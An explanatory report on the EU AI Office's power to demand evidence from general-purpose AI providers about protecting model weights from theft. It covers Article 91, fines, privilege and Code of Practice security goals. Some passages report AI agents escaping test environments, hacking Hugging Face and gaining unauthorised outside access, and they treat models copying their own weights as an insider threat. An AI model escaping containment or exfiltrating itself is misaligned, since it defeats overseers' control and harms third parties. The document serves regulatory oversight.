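# Security evidence the EU AI Office can demand from general-purpose AI model providers

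## Model weights, the AI Office and the duty to protect them

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies developing general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. EU law calls these companies providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to compel providers to hand over documents and information. In its first requests, dated 24 August 2026, it asked how they guard their models against theft.

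### What a thief would take

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights. They start out close to random. Training repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are the product of nearly everything the developer paid for (the computing, the data and the researchers' time). Anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without the developer.

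Model weight files are large but manageable. In a common storage format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in just under two days.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. The developer also has no way to reach the copy afterwards, and many of its safeguards no longer apply. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list typical safeguards: filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Filtering and vetting only work while the developer runs the servers. The trained refusals are copied with the weights, but further training can remove them.

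The law also has no remedy once a foreign intelligence service has a copy of the weights. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order binds only the company that put the model on the market.

A state might steal a model's weights to save the cost of training its own model and the scarce chips that training needs. A spy agency could also run the stolen copy without leaving its questions in the provider's records, as it would if it used the commercial service. It could also study the weights for weaknesses in a model that other governments and companies rely on. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the risks that providers following the EU's code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful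 manipulation; and loss of control. Apart from loss of control, these largely match areas that some military and intelligence services already work on.

### Which models the duty covers

The legal basis is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems or applications.

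That is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model of that size typically has about a billion weights. The rule is only indicative, so a model above the threshold may not count if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it may still count.

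The cybersecurity duty applies only to a smaller class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act offers two ways into it:

- The model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once the total computation used in training passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines.
- The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

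The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but this does not suspend its duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, it treats the provider as bound from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. CSET's examples of models in the class in 2025 were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

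The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, it leaves out a developer's newest model until release, even though that model may sit on the company's servers for months and is probably the one a foreign intelligence service wants most.

Some of the surrounding text supports the opposite reading. The duty to notify can arise before training has finished. The European Commission also treats internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union. Providers that sign the Code have accepted that managing systemic risk includes development before release. A request about an unreleased model is therefore easier to justify if the provider has signed the Code. Whether or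 not it has signed, the AI Office should ask whether the company already uses the model internally, and for what.

### What "adequate" protection means

In one line, Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The July 2026 amendments did not change this provision. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has no entry between Article 50 and Article 56.

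The Act does not define "adequate". Two recitals come closest to explaining it. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. *Recital 114* applies the duty whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product. Under *Recital 115*, protection should take account of accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Providers could achieve this by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through operational security, cybersecurity policies, and digital and physical access controls.

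The duty therefore covers theft, deliberate publication of the weights by an employee, and accidental exposure, such as saving them in the wrong folder. The recital refers to protecting the model and its physical infrastructure "if appropriate", along the entire lifecycle, and a provider might read this as making the protection of buildings and machines optional. Article 55 has no such qualifier, and an article prevails over a recital, so a request about data centres should cite the article. The article also does not limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns, and many developers rent theirs.

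The harder dispute is over which attackers the protection must stop. Neither the article nor the recitals mention state attackers. A provider can argue that "adequate" means good commercial practice, and that no private company can be expected to hold off an intelligence service. The counterargument is that the recital calls for controls appropriate to the circumstances and the risks involved. If a model could help build a weapon or break into critical systems, the attackers with the most to gain from it are part of the risk, and protection that ignores them is hard to call adequate. This second reading seems better for the most capable models, but no court has to accept it, and it leaves open how much security is enough.

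### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is the EU's attempt to turn these short duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter covers theft. Under Commitment 6 of that chapter, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the models' lifecycle, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. Each signatory also states in a Security Goal which attackers it intends to stop.

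Signing is voluntary. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that Meta cited legal uncertainty and measures that go beyond the Act.

A provider that signs and follows the Code is not presumed to comply with the Act. Recital 41 of the July 2026 amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), rules out a presumption of conformity and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The same act removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union. Samwald and colleagues had already written in the Code itself that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET's 2025 statement that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" is therefore wrong now, and may have been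 wrong when it was written.

Providers can still rely on the Code under Article 55(2) until a harmonised European standard exists, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Complying with such a standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them.

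Christoph reports that, in its guidelines, the Commission offers signatories increased trust and tells non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The difference is sensible because a signatory has already described its security to the Office under the Code, while the Office may have to ask a non-signatory for the basic facts first. But the Office's trust in signatories should affect how much it asks, not how it judges the answers, since a company can sign in good faith and still have a badly guarded server.

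### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. It also ends once the provider has published the weights or securely deleted them. The rationale is that nobody has reason to steal weights that are already public, or a model less capable than one they can download.

Commitment 6's exemption for models inferior to a public one is reasonable, but the commitment includes no test for "inferior". A model might be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities, so a thief would still gain something by stealing it. Each time a developer publishes a stronger model, more private models also become inferior to a public one. A provider that relies on the exemption should be ready to name the public model and show how the two compare in the areas where misuse would be worst.

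Only the Code contains this exemption. Article 55(1)(d) has no equivalent, so a model exempt from Commitment 6 is still subject to that article for as long as it is classified as a systemic-risk model. A low level of protection might well be adequate for such a model, but the provider would still have to justify that level by the risk.

### When the duties apply

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
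| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for models placed on the market from this date |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and to work with them towards full compliance. This grace period covered the first year and ended on 2 August 2026.

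The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the last date as the deadline for bringing older models into compliance, so a provider can fairly reply that a model it released in spring 2025 is not yet subject to Article 55(1)(d). The AI Office should therefore ask when each model first reached the EU market. The later deadline may matter less than it seems, because companies often keep old and new weights on the same systems, and the newer model alone justifies questions about those systems.

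### What the Office gets to see

Providers answer a request with documents such as policies, certificates, auditors' reports and extracts from logs. The AI Office has few people to read them. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

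The main difficulty is the kind of attacker involved, and more readers would not remove it. A state attacker is an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working for one, with a large budget, patience and the ability to recruit or coerce a company's employees. It will usually try to take the weights unnoticed, because a developer that knows about a theft can close the route and warn others.

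Suppose two providers tell the Office that they know of no theft. No one has ever broken into the first, while the second had its weights stolen a year ago and has not found out. Both replies are honest, and they may be identical, including the attached certificates. The Office has to work out which documents, if any, would differ between the two companies.

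## What a request for information can compel, and its limits

The AI Office's main tool for getting such documents is Article 91 of the AI Act. A provider that ignores a request or gives a false answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the article applies only to the provider, so an auditor or a cloud company can withhold its files. Lawyers also dispute whether the article covers models still in testing.

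### What the Office can ask for

The current text of *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The power formally belongs to the Commission as a whole, and the AI Office exercises it.

The required documentation contains little about theft of model weights. Article 53 requires providers to describe how they built and tested a model. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to document serious incidents and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model itself misbehave. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) includes no documentation requirement, so a provider could follow the documentation rules without any written record of how it guards its weights.

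The AI Office has to request nearly all security evidence as additional information. Such a request can probably compel documents as well as answers to questions, because the fine for ignoring an Article 91 request covers requests "for a document or for information". A provider might still argue that "information" means only answers, and that it can withhold any document that Articles 53 and 55 don't require, so a careful request includes both a written answer and the document that supports it.

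The Office can request information without suspecting a breach, but it must be able to connect each item it requests to a duty in the Act. For example, a list of everyone who can copy the model's weights is easy to connect to the cybersecurity duty. The minutes of one board meeting about a break-in might be too, but a full year of board minutes is not.

| Evidence | Ground in Article 91 | Likely objection |
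|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | Additional information | Hardly any, since companies show certificates to customers |
| Auditor's report | Additional information | The auditor's confidentiality terms, or legal privilege |
| Access logs | Additional information | Volume, and employees' personal data |
| Insider-risk files | Additional information | Personal data and employment law |
| Red-team report on the company's systems | Additional information | Unrepaired weaknesses, exploit code, legal privilege |
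| Adversarial tests of the model | Documentation under Article 55 | Hardly any, but the tests have little to do with theft |

The Office can demand anything in the table that the provider has a copy of. The objections mostly affect how much it gets and in what form. Insider-risk files are the most difficult case because they may contain background checks or colleagues' suspicions about a named person. EU data protection law allows a company to hand over personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the Office rarely needs the names. To check whether a provider cuts off access when people leave, the Office could ask for the date each person left and the date their access ended, with code numbers instead of names.

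### How a request proceeds

Before sending a request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 does not prescribe what this dialogue should cover. The dialogue can save time, for example by establishing what the provider calls its internal reports, so that the formal request uses the right names.

What a provider tells the Office in such a dialogue has less legal force than a reply to a formal request. The Act punishes incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it's unclear whether that covers statements made outside a formal request. If a provider makes an important claim in the dialogue, such as "nobody outside the security team can export the weights", the Office should ask about it in the formal request.

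The Act's scientific panel can also prompt a request for information. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts whose tasks include alerting the Office to systemic risks and advising it on how to classify and evaluate models. If the panel makes a "duly substantiated" request, the Commission may, but need not, ask a provider for information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Because the information only has to serve the panel's work, and need not help to assess one provider's compliance, this route would suit a question such as whether several developers depend on the same vulnerable chip or storage product.

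Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not require a warning about the fine for failing to answer at all, but a drafter should include one anyway, for reasons the August requests make clear.

The provider or its representative must reply, through people with legal authority to act for the company. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong. A lawyer or EU representative may know little about how the servers work. The Office can ask who supplied each answer and what that person checked, to avoid a dispute over who misunderstood whom if an answer is later corrected.

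### The first requests

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

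Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know whether laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Above all, Virkkunen said, it was asking how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. Other questions dealt with:

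- how much access developers give to outside evaluators
- what they do with security recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The question covers theft by AI as well as by spies and hackers. A developer's own AI agents often run on its internal systems with permission to move files, and an agent could copy weights on its own initiative or because someone had manipulated it. A provider that addresses only employees and outside attackers has given an incomplete answer.

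Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Press accounts differ on what the companies were asked. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), said that more than 30 companies had received questions about safety and security, with transparency and copyright following later. Mätzler's account suggests a possible explanation, which is that many providers got a request but only those with systemic-risk models got the extra questions. If so, the group that had to explain its defences against theft is probably much smaller than 30. It may include Chinese companies, since Virkkunen confirmed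 to Reuters that the Commission had also written to Chinese start-ups.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests from the Office, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, which it judged insufficient.

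Virkkunen did not publicly name either company. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech of 14 October that lists the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. On 9 October, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The questions, deadlines and replies are not public. It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received separate requests about the incidents or whether Euronews was describing the August requests. In October Virkkunen was still assessing the replies, and no report mentions a finding against any company.

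### What makes a request "simple"

The term "request for information" comes from EU competition law, which has two kinds of request. A company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it answers wrongly, but it must answer a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act describes only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

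A provider could still argue that a simple request is voluntary. Article 91 requires a warning about incorrect or misleading answers only, which resembles the warning in a simple request under competition law. The procedure Euractiv describes also resembles competition law. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a fine for not answering comes after that.

The first request is probably already binding, because the Act punishes failure to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not mention a second one. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* also reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August 2026. On this reading, the second letter is legally unnecessary but sensible, because a provider that has ignored two requests can hardly claim to have misunderstood.

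The label "simple request" also affects when a provider can go to court. Companies can challenge an EU measure in the EU courts, normally within two months, only if it has binding legal effects. A provider that thinks a simple request goes too far may therefore have to sue quickly if the request is binding, but otherwise has to wait for a binding measure. The Office could remove much of the doubt by dropping the word "simple", or by adding that an answer is compulsory and that failure to answer can lead to a fine.

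### The fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

That maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to comply with a request, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider can therefore be fined as much for a false statement about its security as for weak security.

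Neither the 1% maximum fine that some accounts give for false information nor the 7% in the Reuters report applies to a provider answering the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The 1% probably comes from Article 99, which sets that limit for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems. The 7% is also from Article 99, where it applies to prohibited uses of AI.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings, and give it a chance to respond. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for each day of delay, but does not give the Commission the power to impose them. The Commission does have that power in competition cases. If an AI provider stalls, the Office's only option seems to be a fine, which takes longer.

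The threat of a fine cannot make a provider report a theft it never noticed. The Office should instead ask what the provider searched for, over which period and in which systems, because a correct answer would then reveal a careless search.

### Deadlines, delivery and confidentiality

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural rules on deadlines and document delivery that very likely apply to replies to information requests. A provider could question whether the regulation governs an ordinary request, because its stated subject is model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. But the deadline rules cover any time limit under the AI Act, and the delivery rules cover documents sent to or from the Commission in general. The Commission can avoid the question by setting out the delivery terms in the request.

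The regulation sets no standard deadline. When the Commission sets one, it must consider the provider's interests and the need to move quickly. The period starts on the next working day after the event that triggers it. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sound and whether a delay could harm the investigation. Delay can do harm when the evidence is in logs, since many systems overwrite old records automatically. Before granting more time, the Office should get the provider to confirm that it has stopped the deletion.

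Providers must send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature (one that meets the EU's strictest standard for proving who signed). Documents count as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement, so a provider that uploads its files late on the last day may miss the deadline.

A file that contains malware counts as not received. A red-team report may include the exploit code that the testers used, which a virus scanner will flag as malware, and the provider could then miss its deadline. The Commission must tell the sender promptly and allow a reasonable time to correct the submission, so a fine for this alone is unlikely.

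The Office can avoid the problem by asking providers to leave out working code and instead describe which system the weakness affected, what access it gave, and when they fixed it. That is usually enough to judge whether the testers could have reached the weights. If the code itself matters, the Office and the provider can agree on a separate way to hand it over.

Some providers would rather deliver a description of their security defences by hand than upload it. The regulation allows post only if digital delivery is impossible or exceedingly difficult, and hand delivery only if post does not work either. It does not mention the sensitivity of the information as a reason to use either method.

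The confidentiality rules depend on the stage of the case. Before the European Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the general protection in Article 78 of the Act applies. After that, the Commission's regulation adds its own rules. The Commission may require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version with the secrets blacked out. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

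A provider that has received preliminary findings against it may ask to see the Commission's file. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can then read all the documents without redactions, but may not share the contents with the provider. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the provider's need for it in its defence.

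The file may contain other companies' documents. If the Office judges one developer's security by comparing it with a rival's, experts working for the first developer could read the rival's description of its defences. Those experts would have signed undertakings, but each extra reader is another person a state attacker might recruit. The Office has good reason to keep such comparisons out of the file unless it needs them.

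The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, as weak security usually does, the period starts when it stops. Each request for information, and even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years (longer if a court case suspends the period). This rule is useful when a theft comes to light late. A provider that expects to need its records as a defence should keep them for longer than its usual retention period.

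### Purpose, workload and self-incrimination

The AI Act does not settle how precise a request must be, how much work it may require, or whether a provider can refuse to incriminate itself. The EU courts have answered these questions in competition cases. Those rulings do not automatically govern Article 91, but a court would probably start from them, because they rest largely on principles that bind the Commission in every field, such as proportionality and the rights of defence, and because Article 91 closely follows the wording of the competition rules.

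In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information that the Commission had sent to a cement producer. The questions were extensive, but the Commission had explained its suspicions only in vague and general terms, even though it already knew enough to be more specific. The AI Office would be taking a risk if it stated its purpose only as "to assess compliance with the AI Act". It would be safer to name the model, the period, Article 55(1)(d) and the issue, for example whether the provider adequately protected the weights against theft by outsiders and employees.

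The ruling may not fully apply to the AI Office's requests. It concerned a formal decision in a cartel investigation, where the Commission must say what it suspects. The Office supervises providers continuously and may ask questions without suspecting anything. Its opening request can therefore be fairly broad, though vagueness is harder to justify in a follow-up about a particular break-in.

In *Qualcomm* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld a Commission demand for information over the chipmaker's objection that it had to search for data and process it into a form it did not keep. By analogy, a provider cannot refuse to give the AI Office a list of the accounts that can read its weights merely because no such list exists. It can compile one by querying the records it already has.

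Compiling a list is different from creating new evidence. A provider that has never hired a red team has no findings to supply, and Article 91 does not mention ordering a test. The Office can ask why there was no test and record the answer. Other cases are less clear. If a provider has raw logs but has never examined them for signs of copying, a request to run one defined search looks like compiling, whereas a request for a full forensic investigation by outside specialists looks like new work. A court could disagree with this distinction.

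The rule on self-incrimination comes from *Orkem* (1989). A company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach. The Commission may not force it to admit the breach, which is for the Commission to prove. Under the same rule, a provider could refuse to answer "Was your protection of the weights inadequate in March?" but would have to say how many people had access that month and hand over an internal memo from the time that called the protection inadequate. Answers to factual questions are also better evidence, because they leave the judgement to the Office.

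### Reports that lawyers commissioned

After a break-in, an American company often has its lawyers hire the security firm that investigates. The aim is to bring the report under legal privilege, so that the company can keep it from opponents in court. It is doubtful that privilege would also keep the report from the AI Office.

In *AM & S* (1982), the Court of Justice protected written communications between a company and its lawyer on two conditions. The communication must serve the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent and entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that in-house lawyers do not count as independent, even if they belong to a bar association.

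A report that a security firm wrote for a New York law firm would probably fail this test, because New York lawyers normally have no right to practise in the EU. A provider could improve its chances by commissioning the work through a lawyer in Brussels, although the report's author would still be an engineer rather than a lawyer. In 2007, at an earlier stage of the *Akzo* case, the General Court accepted that preparatory papers can be privileged, but only if the company produced them exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence, and a report that the security team also used to repair its systems had another purpose.

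American providers can object that this rule dates from before global companies routinely took advice across borders, and that where a lawyer is licensed has little bearing on a client's need for confidential advice. A court might extend the protection, but until one does, the Office can reasonably ask for such reports.

A provider may also resist a voluntary request because, in the United States, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged report to a regulator risks losing the privilege against everyone else, including customers who sue over the same incident. The company can more easily argue that it had no choice if the demand was binding. Even a cooperative provider may therefore prefer a clearly compulsory request to a voluntary one.

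Legal privilege does not cover the facts of a breach. The Office can ask when the intruder entered, which accounts they used and whether those accounts could read the model weights, and the provider cannot refuse just because a lawyer's report contains the same facts. For each document the provider withholds as privileged, it should at least state the author, date, recipients and purpose.

### The "strictly necessary" test

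Article 78(2) of the Act also limits what the authorities may request to data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). They must protect the data they receive and delete it once they no longer need it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this wording puts regulators at a disadvantage. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", and authorities must meet a high standard, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming trade secrecy. The point about "strictly necessary" has some force, because a provider can dispute every item in a long request and the Office will have to defend each one.

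Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this kind of request. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets they have obtained, but it does not give companies a right to withhold them, and Article 91 contains no exception for them. A provider that claims a document is confidential must still supply it, though the claim bears on how the Office should handle it.

The risk of theft is a better reason than trade secrecy for the Office to ask for less. If it held red-team reports and network diagrams from all the leading developers, it would be a very attractive target for the same intelligence services it worries about. That risk would also persist, since the Office could argue that it needs the documents for as long as a fine is possible.

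Requests made in stages are therefore more likely to meet the test. The Office could first request the contents page and summary of an audit report, then the chapters on the systems that store weights. For logs, it could first request a description of what the provider records, then a sample from dates it chooses. A provider may offer to let officials read the most sensitive papers on its premises. Article 91 does not oblige the Office to accept, and reading the papers on site would leave it without a copy for any later dispute. For a diagram of unrepaired weaknesses, however, on-site reading may be safer.

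### Documents that other companies hold

Article 91 covers only the provider of the model concerned, but others hold much of the best evidence. An auditor keeps working papers showing what it tested and which problems it decided to leave out of its report. A cloud company that hosts the weights has its own records of who entered the data centre and which of its engineers had access to the machines.

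The Office cannot use Article 91 to demand these papers from the auditor or the host, whereas in competition law the Commission can send requests to any company, including one it does not suspect of anything. A cloud company that also develops models can receive a request as a provider, but the additional information must be necessary to assess that company's own compliance, so the questions should concern its own models and not a rival's weights on its servers.

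The Office can ask the provider for its copies of the hosting company's documents, and for anything the provider has a contractual right to obtain. Many hosting contracts give large customers the right to see audit reports, and some include a right to inspect. It is unsettled whether a provider must use these rights to answer a request. The argument for requiring it is that a company should not be able to disclose less because it chose to rent servers rather than own them. A confidentiality clause should not override a legal duty, although the provider may need time to notify the other party.

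If the provider has neither a copy nor a right to one, the AI Office learns that the provider relies on protection it cannot check.

An auditor or host can also help voluntarily. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a company that volunteers documents agrees that the provider under investigation may get access to them through the case file. A host that wants to keep the provider as a customer may therefore hesitate to volunteer any.

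### Foreign secrecy and export law

Most of the leading providers are American or Chinese, and their governments restrict some of what they may send abroad. American export-control law can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technical information to foreigners, including some information about hacking tools. If an American agency tested a provider's defences, parts of the findings may be classified.

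China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is arguable whether the AI Office is such a body, but a cautious company would ask its government first. Separate Chinese rules from the same year restrict sharing information about undisclosed software vulnerabilities with foreign organisations, which could cover the most useful parts of a red-team report.

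Article 91 has no exception for foreign law, and the EU could hardly supervise foreign companies if their governments could block its requests. However, a fine requires intention or negligence, so a provider that applied for a licence to disclose the information and was refused has a much better defence than one that only cited the law in general terms. The Office should ask for the exact provision, the documents it affects and proof that the provider sought permission. It can also ask for a redacted version, since the number of weaknesses found and the dates of repair are rarely secret.

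Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A provider may want to know whether the Commission could share its reply this way.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The October reports exposed a dispute over when the Act applies. Both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

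A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle.

The European Commission can support the wider view with Recital 114, which calls for evaluations before a model's first release and for measures along its whole lifecycle. But the recital cannot override the articles, and it fits just as well with a narrower reading. On that reading, a provider that releases a model must be able to show that it was careful beforehand. The Office could then ask about a model's past once the model is on the market, but not about a model that the developer never releases.

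The official's argument works for an escaped agent, because an escape leaves victims, but it works badly for theft. If an intelligence service copies an unreleased model and uses it in secret, the Commission would have no visible effect on the EU market to point to.

A less contentious way for the Office to get evidence about theft is to ask about models already on sale. If released and unreleased weights share systems, a break-in on those systems is evidence about how well the released model is protected, whatever the intruder was looking for. The Office can therefore ask which systems hold the weights of released models, and then ask about every incident on those systems, including incidents during testing. A provider that keeps its newest, unreleased model on completely separate systems could still refuse to discuss those systems, at least if it has not signed the Code and does not use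 the model in its products or services.

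## Which attacker the evidence must address and what is already on file

A safeguard that stops one attacker may do little against another. If two employees have to approve every copy of the weights, a disgruntled researcher can't take them alone, but an intelligence service that has broken into the approval software can. The Office therefore needs to know which attacker the provider was defending against before it can judge a document. Signatories of the Code have already put that in writing, along with much of what the Office would otherwise have to ask for in a first request.

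### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a signatory's Security Goal must name the attackers it covers, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The signatory must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of its models when setting the goal.

The glossary describes the non-state outsider as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but start with no access to the company. Insiders include employees such as managers and researchers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy their own weights. Accidental leaks also count as an insider threat.

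Measure 6.1 does not mention states, and the Code does not define which actors count as "other expected threat actors". A signatory must still address these actors, because the glossary makes everything listed after "including" part of the minimum. Measure 6.1 ties the Security Goal to the model's capabilities rather than the provider's past experience, so the provider of one of the world's most capable models would have a weak case for leaving out states because it knows of no past attack by a state. If a Security Goal leaves out states, the Office can ask for the threat assessment behind that choice.

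Leaving out states also excludes fewer attackers than a provider may think. An intelligence officer who takes a job at the company to steal the weights is probably an insider under the glossary's definition, regardless of which government they work for.

The Office could settle the matter in guidance. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code say they want the Office to keep supplementing it with advice on how to comply. They also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the safety and security chapter. With so few, the Office could compare all their Security Goals and ask a provider why it lists fewer attackers than the others.

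### The firmer floor in the third draft

An earlier version of the Code, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), was more specific. It committed signatories to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, and gave SL4 and SL5 as examples of higher goals. These levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. SL3 means protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used the same minimum in a sample safety framework for AI developers.

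The final Code does not set a security level. It mentions RAND's report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that providers can compare their security against. The third draft protected training code, training data and algorithmic insights as well as the weights, but the detailed safeguards in the final version focus on the weights.

The change matters less for non-state attackers than for states. The glossary's ten professionals with €1 million match RAND's attacker for SL3 almost word for word, though RAND's budget is in dollars. For states, the text no longer includes SL4 and SL5, so the Office has to rely on the words "other expected threat actors" to argue that a provider should aim higher than SL3.

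### RAND's five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level by the class it should stop. SL1 is the security needed against OC1, SL2 against OC2, and so on.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
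| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
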